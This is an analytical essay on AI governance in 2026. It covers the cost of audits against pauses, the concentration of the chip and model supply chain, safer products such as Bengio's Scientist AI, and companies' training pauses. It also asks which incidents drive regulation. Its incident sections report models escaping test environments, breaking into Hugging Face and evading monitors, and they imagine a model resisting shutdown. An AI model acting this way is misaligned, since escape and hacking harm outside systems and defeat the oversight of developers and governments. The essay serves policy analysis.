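Many safety measures would delay AI very little. For example, placing 1,000 auditors inside frontier developers would cost the United States $500 million a year, assuming $500,000 for each auditor and their equipment. That is less than twice what NASA spends on planetary defence. By the same method as before, the audits would be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction by about one in 7.5 million. Companies might also lose some sales if an audit delayed a release. Incident reporting should cost even less than audits.

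American companies have already accepted some of this in principle. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. The accord places little burden on them because it relies on them to police themselves.

A permanent ban on stronger AI is at the other end of the scale. The range for a ban in the table below comes from putting the low and high estimates of AI's benefits into Jones's formula for W.

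| Measure | What people would give up | Fall in extinction risk that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Audits, monitoring and incident reporting | About $500 million a year and some short delays | About one in 7.5 million |
| A one-year pause | A year of progress | 0.04 to 3.1 percentage points |
| A permanent ban | All the benefits of stronger AI | 0.7 to 29 percentage points |

Audits and monitoring could reduce misuse and catch some misbehaviour at low cost. They are easily worth the money, but they don't remove most of the danger. An auditor can discover that a model is evading its monitors without knowing how to make it stop, and the developer may then have to choose between accepting the risk and pausing. The risk from AI therefore has only a partial cheap remedy. Loss of control of a superintelligence mostly lacks one, because nobody has a reliable fix except not building the superintelligence.

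How much people would lose by not building superintelligence depends on what weaker or more specialised systems can do. If those systems could provide most of the same new medicines and economic growth, people might lose fairly little, much as the weapons laboratories lost little under the test ban because they could test underground.

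## Whether a few AI producers could be regulated and have something safer to sell

How hard AI companies would fight a limit depends partly on what else they could sell. DuPont stopped resisting the ozone treaty once it expected to profit from replacements for CFCs. Governments also had fewer than six large producers to deal with. Frontier AI likewise comes from a handful of companies, which rely on even fewer suppliers, but it is much harder to name a safer product that would earn these companies as much.

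### How few companies frontier AI depends on

Manufacturers print the circuits of the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that can do this. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make about nine in ten of the world's most advanced chips, and Nvidia in California designs most of the chips that train AI. Cloud companies buy these chips in huge numbers and rent them out, often to frontier developers. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) counts three frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), with xAI as a possible fourth.

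The shares below for chips and cloud computing are rough industry estimates from 2025.

| Stage | Leading companies | Share | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | All sales | A Chinese prototype |
| Making advanced chips | TSMC | About 90% | Samsung, Intel, China's SMIC |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia | About 60% by computing power, 80% or more by revenue | Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei |
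| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Just over 60% together | Oracle, Alibaba, developers' own data centres |
| Frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, perhaps xAI | Nearly all of the most capable models | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba |
| CFCs, mid-1970s | DuPont | Nearly 25% | ICI and a few other large chemical companies |

The first three stages are all more concentrated than CFC production was, but they would give governments different kinds of control. If ASML stopped selling machines tomorrow, existing chips would keep working, and AI developers would not feel the effect for years. A cloud company could cut off a customer within minutes, but Google and xAI can train models in their own data centres.

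### Copies, cheaper training and China

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run or modify the models. Goldstein and Salib find that the best of these open-weight models are about six months behind the frontier.

Catching up is also much cheaper than leading. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said the last stage of training its R1 model cost $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the model R1 was built on. OpenAI had spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, though DeepSeek's figures exclude earlier experiments. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $16 million in four years, even if chips got no cheaper.

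Goldstein and Salib use this pattern to argue that governments needn't worry about an AI monopoly, because customers will always have a cheap alternative. That alternative is a problem for a government that wants to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation. Limiting the leading companies would slow their followers somewhat, since followers learn from the leaders' research and sometimes train on the answers of the leaders' models, a practice called distillation. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, though Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

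China is building its own supply chain for AI chips. Huawei designs the chips and SMIC makes them with older lithography machines, at higher cost and in smaller numbers. China therefore still produces only about 4% as much AI compute as the United States. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet made a working chip. Western export controls slow this work, but they also give China a strong reason to finish it. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions instead gave countries a reason to join the treaty, because members were exempt from them.

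Judged by the same test as the precedents, AI partly meets the condition that there be few producers. Three or four American companies could stop work on the most capable models, and perhaps a dozen companies in the United States and China could stop most work on models that are nearly as capable. But others could replace them within a few years. The condition again holds better for loss of control than for misuse, since a criminal may need only a six-month-old model.

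### Three candidates for a safer product

The most familiar safer product is a narrow system, built for one task. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and two of its creators at Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. A system like that can't make plans and doesn't need access to bank passwords. Google and drug companies would profit from a shift to narrow systems, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly sell general assistants, would have to rebuild their businesses.

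Narrow AI systems can replace general ones where the task is well defined and data are plentiful, but they are a poor replacement for an assistant that can both write contracts and repair databases. Narrow systems can also be dangerous. In 2022, researchers at a small American drug company showed that software for designing medicines could propose thousands of highly toxic molecules instead. Programming is the harder case, because it is among the most profitable uses of AI, and a system that could only program could still break into computers or help build its successor.

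In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and a group of fellow researchers proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories that fit the evidence. A second part would answer questions by weighing all the plausible theories, so that its answers reflected how uncertain it was. It could help scientists, and it could also check the actions of ordinary AI agents. The probability that an action does harm would be

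P(harm) = Σ P(theory) × P(harm if the theory is true)

Suppose an agent wants to change a hospital's software. The chance of harm is 0.1% under a theory with a 90% probability of being right, and 5% under a rival theory with a 10% probability. The combined chance is 0.09% + 0.5%, or 0.59%. If the hospital's limit is 0.5%, the system blocks the change, even though the risk is below the limit under the more likely theory.

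Bengio has founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. Laboratories might pay for the system's scientific answers, and companies that sell agents might pay to have it check them, especially if a law or an insurer required checks. But a system that only answers questions doesn't do the work that customers now buy agents to do. Somebody could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. It looks promising as a check on agents, but companies would still be selling the dangerous product, with a check added.

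The last safer product that developers could sell is the same model, released later or in stages. American officials imposed something like this in the summer of 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Customers eventually get nearly everything they want, and developers keep selling their older models in the meantime. The extra weeks also give owners of other software time to fix its flaws. Any competitors that the delay did not cover would benefit most. Slower release doesn't stop a model from misbehaving before release, as several did that summer, so training would also have to be slower or better guarded.

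### Why DuPont's bargain is hard to copy

Price is probably not the main obstacle to selling safer AI. Producers expected to charge five to ten times as much for CFC substitutes as for CFCs. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and the company says it won't pass the increase on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If such monitoring were enough for safety, AI companies could afford it more easily than refrigerator makers could afford new coolants.

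The larger difference is in what customers pay for. Refrigerator owners wanted cold food and did not care whether the refrigerant contained chlorine, so chemists could remove the chlorine without making refrigerators less useful. Companies buy AI agents for their ability to handle many kinds of tasks and work for hours unsupervised, and these same abilities would make loss of control dangerous. A developer that removed them would have a safer product but far fewer customers.

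DuPont's history offers some encouragement, because the market for its substitutes depended on regulation. Few companies will pay for Bengio's proposed independent check on every agent while their competitors run agents without one. A legal requirement could create a market for these checks and draw in researchers, as the ozone treaty did for substitutes. But DuPont also expected few competitors in substitutes, while a frontier developer has no assurance that it would lead the market for narrow systems or safety checks.

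Today's AI products partly meet the condition that producers have something safer to sell, because narrow systems and staged release cover some uses, though at a lower profit. Superintelligence does not meet it, because nobody has described a product that would do everything customers hope to get from a superintelligence without the danger of losing control of it.

### What the companies' employees asked for

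A frontier developer with no safer product to sell can give up part of its business or keep going. It will be more willing to give something up if its competitors do the same. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement based on that idea. They warned that AI research could soon be largely automated, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request was for the American government to support international work on the technical and political means of pacing automated AI development.

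The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment. The list soon had more than 1,300 names. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an early count that compares signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Many of the others may not have been asked, and senior researchers signed at a much higher rate.

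Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. OpenAI was more cautious, saying only that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

The statement did not call for a pause. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want one, but wanted governments to prepare a way of slowing down in case it became necessary. Mowshowitz thinks this restraint made so many signatures possible. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants a halt, considers the wording far too soft. He argues that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately.

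Both have a point. A company could endorse the request without changing its plans, so the endorsements are weak evidence that companies would accept a slowdown. They are better evidence that the people building AI don't expect competition to lead to a safe speed.

### Pauses, a public agreement and a lawsuit

OpenAI slowed down first, after its own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while researchers tested smaller ones. OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays". Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down.

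By September, state legislators were asking for more. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the developers to negotiate a joint pacing framework immediately and let outsiders verify it. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. He feared that a swarm of rogue AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and he promised outside evaluators the same access that employees have. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised similar access. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei that day. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’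 in AI*.

Six days later, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's company is now called. They argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly are giving paying customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law.

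American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer, but each may decide on its own to slow down. The plaintiffs will have to show that an essay and some approving posts amounted to an agreement. They may also struggle to show that anyone slowed down because of it. Still, the suit could discourage the detailed talks that a real pacing agreement would need. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety discussions, while Altman thought companies could start without one. Congress passed a law in 1998 that let competitors cooperate on Y2K repairs, but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful AI companies.

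OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

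Anthropic followed on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has postponed pretraining its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. In a second essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, including audits, evaluators with employee-like access, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

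### Whether the companies want to be bound

On a charitable reading, AI companies are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two developers values a joint slowdown at 3 points, a race at 2, racing while the other slows down at 4, and slowing down while the other races at 1. Each gains a point by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. A penalty of more than one point for racing would make slowing down the better choice for both. A company in this position would sincerely want such a rule but would still race until it had one.

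Critics suspect that the companies want a competitive advantage, or cover while they keep developing AI. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Siddiqui (2026) points out in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman raised the possibility of a joint pause when OpenAI was so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by pausing, particularly if its rivals pause too. Musk's support for Amodei may not be independent, because Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres.

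The companies' record is mixed. Both of OpenAI's pauses delayed its work, but both followed accidents, so they don't show that it would slow down when nothing had gone wrong. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, and on 5 November the press presented this as contradicting Amodei's appeal, for instance in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). METR's data mostly came from before the appeal, so they can't show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards. The January delay is better evidence of restraint, though it lasted only a month or two.

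Lobbying is also hard to interpret. Axios reported on 9 September that Alex Bores accused OpenAI of lobbying against mandatory audits in states including Massachusetts. The same day, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company supported independent audits in Massachusetts. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had changed its position, and Lehane admits that it now backs some bills it had previously declined to endorse.

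Lehane wants binding national rules to cover only the few frontier laboratories, mostly exempting open-weight models. That counts against the suspicion that OpenAI wants rules to crush smaller competitors. But companies six months behind the frontier would be free to catch up. A rule that covered them too would protect the public better and would also protect the leading companies' profits, so those companies' support for it would be weak evidence of their motives.

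Conduct is informative when a company that only wanted cover would be unlikely to copy it. Suppose someone thinks the two readings are equally likely. If 95% of sincere companies and 85% of insincere ones would endorse a vague statement, an endorsement raises the probability of sincerity only from 50% to 53%. If 80% of sincere companies and 20% of insincere ones would accept auditors with the power to stop a training run, acceptance raises it to 80%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a few kinds of conduct deserve more attention than another joint statement:

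- A company supports a specific bill that would have blocked one of its own recent models, and its lobbyists and trade associations do the same.
- It lets outside evaluators publish how much compute it devotes to training stronger models, without removing the parts that embarrass it.
- It accepts a limit that costs the leader more than the followers, such as a cap near the level of its own best model.
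- It stays stopped when a rival releases something better.

A company's motive for supporting limits may matter less than whether the limits are binding. The ozone treaty worked even though DuPont stood to profit from it, because the limits bound both DuPont and its main competitors. An AI company seeking an advantage from regulation could be just as useful to a government that writes the rules itself, but the company would be a bad choice to write the rules or check its own compliance.

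Anthropic's delay will soon provide some evidence. If the company publishes the safety standard it is waiting to meet and lets an outsider confirm the standard has been met before training starts, the delay will look like a limit. If it resumes in January because a competitor has moved ahead, the critics will have a stronger case.

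## What kind of event could prompt action on AI

OpenAI paused its training twice in 2026, both times after an accident. Governments also often wait for something to happen before they act. The ozone hole, the comet that struck Jupiter and the Castle Bravo test all gave politicians a reason to act on dangers that some scientists had already described. But many accidents change nothing, including some that kill many people. Political scientists have been trying to explain since the 1980s why some events prompt action and others don't, and the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 offer a rough test of their explanations.

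### Why some shocks change policy

The American political scientist John Kingdon set out the best-known account of when governments act on a problem in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Governments face far more problems than they can attend to. Experts and campaigners work out solutions, often years before anyone in power wants them, while elections and public opinion change what politicians are willing to do. Major change becomes possible when officials notice a problem, have a workable solution and see a political reason to adopt it at the same time. Kingdon called this a window of opportunity. Many windows close unused because attention moves to something else.

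A sudden disaster can prompt lawmakers to act. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress had been deadlocked for 14 years over a law on oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 10 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year, which Birkland attributes to public anger at the visible damage.

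Birkland's definition of a focusing event is narrower than Kingdon's. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must harm an identifiable place or group, or show that such harm could follow. The public and officials must learn of it at almost the same time, which makes it harder to keep the problem quiet. He calls such events "potential" focusing events, because nobody can tell in advance which will matter, and he looks for their effects over about two years.

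Birkland has since revised part of his theory. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he no longer assumes that a disaster teaches people what the real problem is. He thinks large events become symbols, and each side gives them the meaning that suits its goals. An event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but it can't create a policy by itself. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, adds that a single event rarely opens a window for policy change, and that experience of several is usually needed. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom change the law, partly because rival groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem.

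### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and COVID-19

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. About 140,000 people left the area, although too little radiation escaped to cause measurable harm. American regulators tightened training and emergency planning, and the nuclear industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own rules, but nobody negotiated a treaty. The accident had caused no harm abroad, and the United States could correct the failures by itself.

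A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear power station detected unusual radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only under Swedish pressure. Within five months, governments had agreed on two treaties, one requiring countries to warn others of a nuclear accident and one on helping each other afterwards. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had experts whom both sides trusted. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the explosion.

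Neither treaty made reactors safer. Governments did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it was much less demanding than many had wanted. The treaties that governments quickly agreed on covered what their experts had already prepared.

COVID-19 did far more damage than either accident. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of the true number run from 19 million to 36 million. Yet the World Health Organization's members took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which they adopted in 2025 without the United States. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement and left the rules on sharing dangerous pathogens for later. Governments disagreed about where the virus had come from, and rich countries bought up vaccines for their own citizens.

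DeLeo and colleagues argue that the pandemic doesn't fit Birkland's definition, because it spread over months, affected all places at once and did not surprise experts. It still dominated the news and the agenda in Congress. A slow crisis can therefore dominate politics without producing much agreement on how to prevent the next one.

These cases suggest that five factors help a shock lead to an international agreement: an existing institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments whose interests align, and a ready remedy. Explanations drawn from a few cases will fit those cases, so it helps to test them on others. Chatham House has studied two others, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and WannaCry, a 2017 malware attack that infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals.

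| Event | Existing institution | Clear cause | Harm crossed borders | Interests aligned | Remedy ready | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | Little need to agree | Yes, within one country | Voluntary safety reviews |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on warnings and aid | Yes, for warnings and aid | Two treaties in five months |
| Financial crisis | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Stricter banking standards |
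| WannaCry | No | Partly: investigators blamed North Korea later | Yes | No | Yes: a software update | Very little |
| COVID-19 | Partly: a weak one | No | Yes | No | Partly: vaccines took a year | A weak treaty after five years |

The two extra cases fit fairly well. The amount of harm predicts the result badly, since the pandemic killed the most people but produced a weak agreement. Of the five factors, "interests aligned" explains the least, because it is almost the same as governments wanting to agree. A finished remedy also seems less necessary than the nuclear cases suggest, since governments signed the ozone treaty while chemists were still working on substitutes for CFCs.

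### The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

In the year after November 2025, several events could have served as warning shots for AI.

| Date | What happened | Official response in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its AI for 80–90% of the work in several successful attacks | A congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing |
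| December 2025 to February 2026 | An attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records | Almost none |
| April 2026 | Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had got out of a closed test environment and posted on public web pages | Almost none |
| 1 July 2026 | The security firm Sysdig reported what it considered the first extortion attack run by an AI agent from start to finish | Almost none |
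| July 2026 | OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped during a test and broken into Hugging Face | Letters, hearings and bills |
| July to September 2026 | Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also entered outside systems during tests | More pressure for action |

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay that recounts most of these incidents, offers two possible reasons why only the Hugging Face breach got politicians' attention. The story may have gripped people because it resembled science fiction, and OpenAI itself stressed how serious the breach was. By contrast, Anthropic had described the April escape deep inside a 244-page document, and the details of the Mexican attacks came from lesser-known security firms.

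The prominence of the announcement can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also publicised the Chinese campaign, which made front pages and was soon forgotten. But people had directed that campaign, whereas OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Prominence combined with the lack of a human operator fits the record, since the April escape also had no operator but was obscure, and only the Hugging Face breach had both features. The severity of the harm explains very little, because the Mexican attacks did more damage to the public than any of the escapes.

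The two features are weak evidence because they were chosen afterwards to fit six cases, and timing may have mattered as much. By July, American politicians were preparing for midterm elections in which AI was a growing issue. The earlier incidents may also have had a delayed effect, as DeLeo and colleagues would expect. Someone who had read about the Chinese hackers in November had less reason to dismiss the Hugging Face breach as a freak accident.

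### What the American government did next

The government had started to act before the breach. In early June, President Trump issued an order asking companies to let officials examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The breach therefore sped up a change already under way, which is how such events work in Birkland's revised theory.

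On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)) and require companies to report incidents (TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* (2026)). On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's Sam Altman for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records of the hacking incident.

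In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal AI department.

Senators from both parties began negotiating a safety bill that month largely because Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over fears of losing control of AI, according to people familiar with the talks cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. His resignation harmed nobody and revealed no new accident, but unlike a chart of capabilities, it gave senators a person whose reasons they could understand.

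Trump chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from entering other systems in unintended ways
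- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord allows for these measures to become law one day but creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled, as Basu reported.

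A White House task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", has since added dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January, and to aim for a board review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

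The administration has more power over AI companies than the accord suggests. In the summer it delayed the release of several models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the administration's unpublished framework for reviewing models a de facto licensing system, and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. The Commerce Department's testing centre would be the natural body to run such reviews, but in November the Associated Press reported that officials there had been told to report informally to a White House office. That raised doubts about the centre's independence (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). Companies have accepted real delays under this system, but it also lets a president approve models without following published rules.

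Congress had passed no frontier safety law by early December, though its proposals had become much more detailed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow or how much AI research runs without people. Only the SAFE bill has support from both parties, with one Republican sponsor. Its emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months.

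In Kingdon's terms, the United States now has a problem that politicians recognise and several draft solutions. Whether the politics favour action is less certain, although Democrats will control Congress from January. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). On Birkland's two-year timescale, nobody can fairly judge what the Hugging Face breach led to until mid-2028.

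### Whether it takes a disaster

Many people who work on AI policy expect little serious action until AI causes a disaster. Chatham House thinks global negotiations are so stuck that it will probably take a major disruption to free them. The evidence since July is mixed. A breach that killed nobody led to audits and draft laws but has not led any government to limit AI development by treaty.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think it is callous to hope for a disaster. They also think it is a mistake, because people may not understand what happened. Suppose an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment decides to let thousands of patients die. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators identify the AI as the cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or stopped following the story.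 On this view, a disaster serves as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and have some idea of what to do next, so campaigners would have to do the same persuading with or without one.

People can misread a frightening event and make strong rules against the wrong thing. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) describes how European opposition to genetically modified food rose sharply after the discovery in the mid-1990s that people could catch mad cow disease. The disease came from feeding cattle the remains of other cattle and had nothing to do with genetic modification. Supermarkets still removed modified food from their shelves, and national bans followed. Similarly, after an AI disaster, governments might ban chatbots for children, or blame a rival country and build military AI faster, while the training of more dangerous models continued.

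Others argue that action on AI doesn't require a warning shot, because AI differs from the dangers people usually compare it with. Politicians could wait for an oil spill before acting, because a spill was never going to kill them. A superintelligence might, and politicians who understood this would treat it like the threat of war. Supporters of this view point out that governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one, and that concern about AI has grown very quickly since the start of 2026.

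The nuclear example only partly supports them. Governments that understood the bomb's power in advance responded by building it, and the early proposals for international control failed. Leaders who become convinced that superintelligence is possible might likewise try to get it first. Fear of AI leads to restraint only if leaders also believe that they couldn't control it, or that their rivals will stop too. Still, the asteroid search, the June order and the effect of Coxon's resignation all show that politicians can take modest steps without deaths to prompt them. The evidence that they need a disaster is much stronger for steps that would require them to give something up.

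### Jobs, children and data centres

Pressure on AI companies could also come from people who never think about superintelligence. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to build a public movement, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives. The result may be somewhat out of date, because the test took place before the 2026 incidents made loss of control easier to picture, but messages about familiar worries probably still have an advantage.

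*AI populism's warning shots*, an essay from spring 2026, describes a growing view that billionaires are forcing AI on everyone else. Some of this anger has turned violent. Attackers targeted Sam Altman's home twice in four days, and somebody fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had approved a data centre. The essay also reports that within about a month, the mood among Washington policymakers changed from paralysis to a rush to produce AI plans. It adds that many groups use AI to justify policies they already wanted.

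Voters can act on this anger locally by blocking data centres. On 3 November 2026, they sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. Before the vote, The Straits Times reported that opponents were worried about electricity demand, utility bills and other local effects.

These votes are closer to mobilization than anything in the White House accord, because communities gave up investment and tax revenue to block data centres. But they are a poor way to make AI safer. A developer can build in another county or country, and can still train a dangerous model in a data centre that raises nobody's electricity bill. Companies could also satisfy the voters without changing their research. Trump has promised that they will make "massive contributions to communities". If cheaper electricity ends the protests, the result will be like that of the test ban, which removed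 the fallout but let the weapons programmes continue.

The protests against data centres may matter more for what politicians learn from them. A candidate who sees protesters defeat data centres nearly everywhere will be less afraid of AI companies' political spending and more willing to support a safety bill. Campaigners would then need to connect data centres to AI safety, for example by pushing for a rule that the largest ones must pass independent safety audits to get permission. Otherwise, anger about electricity bills will mostly lead to rules about those bills rather than about AI safety.

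### Which events would be most likely to lead to limits

Chatham House expects an event to lead to lasting international rules if the problem is undeniable, all the major powers suffer similar harm, technical experts are trusted, and a way to coordinate already exists. The table applies similar tests to six possible events.

| Event | Clear attribution | Visible harm | Crosses borders | Remedy ready |
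|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents disrupt hospitals or power supplies in several countries | Partly: records may identify the model but not who was responsible | Yes | Yes | Partly: repairs and access controls, with no world body to require them |
| A model escapes its developer and resists shutdown for days | Yes, if the developer keeps and shares its records | Partly | Probably | Partly: containment rules and emergency shutdown powers, still in draft |
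| AI trading agents set off a financial crash | Partly: other causes would compete for the blame | Yes | Yes | Yes: regulators can halt trading and restrict the agents |
| Somebody uses AI to create a pandemic | No: even the disease's origin might be in dispute | Yes | Yes | Partly: checks on DNA orders, limits on some models |
| Companies lay off millions of people within a year | Partly: firms cut jobs for many reasons | Yes | Yes | Partly: help with lost income, which wouldn't make AI safer |
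| An insider reveals a serious near miss | Yes, if the documents are genuine | No | No | Partly: audits and a duty to report |

A financial crash would probably bring the fastest international response, because central banks and regulators already work together. But they would mostly write rules for finance, so developers could keep training more powerful models. An engineered pandemic would be the worst trigger on the list because it could kill millions of people, making it a catastrophe rather than a warning. Governments might also spend years arguing over where it came from, as they did with COVID-19.

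People would learn most about loss of control from an escaped model that resisted shutdown, even if it killed no one. The political effect would depend on whom the model harmed. If it damaged only American companies, the Chinese government might see an American failure to exploit. If it disrupted payments or hospitals in both countries, each government would have a reason to want better control of the other's laboratories. Even then, the first agreement would probably cover what officials had already drafted, such as incident reports and emergency contacts, as the Chernobyl treaties did. A limit on training would need a draft text, a way to check compliance and some support in both governments before the event.

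Governments would also have to find out quickly what had happened. They could require developers to keep tamper-proof records of what their agents do, and give investigators from several countries the right to examine those records after an accident. Swedish workers detected the Chernobyl fallout with ordinary radiation monitors, but no comparable instrument exists for AI, so governments will usually have to rely on victims, or on the company that let an AI escape, to report it.
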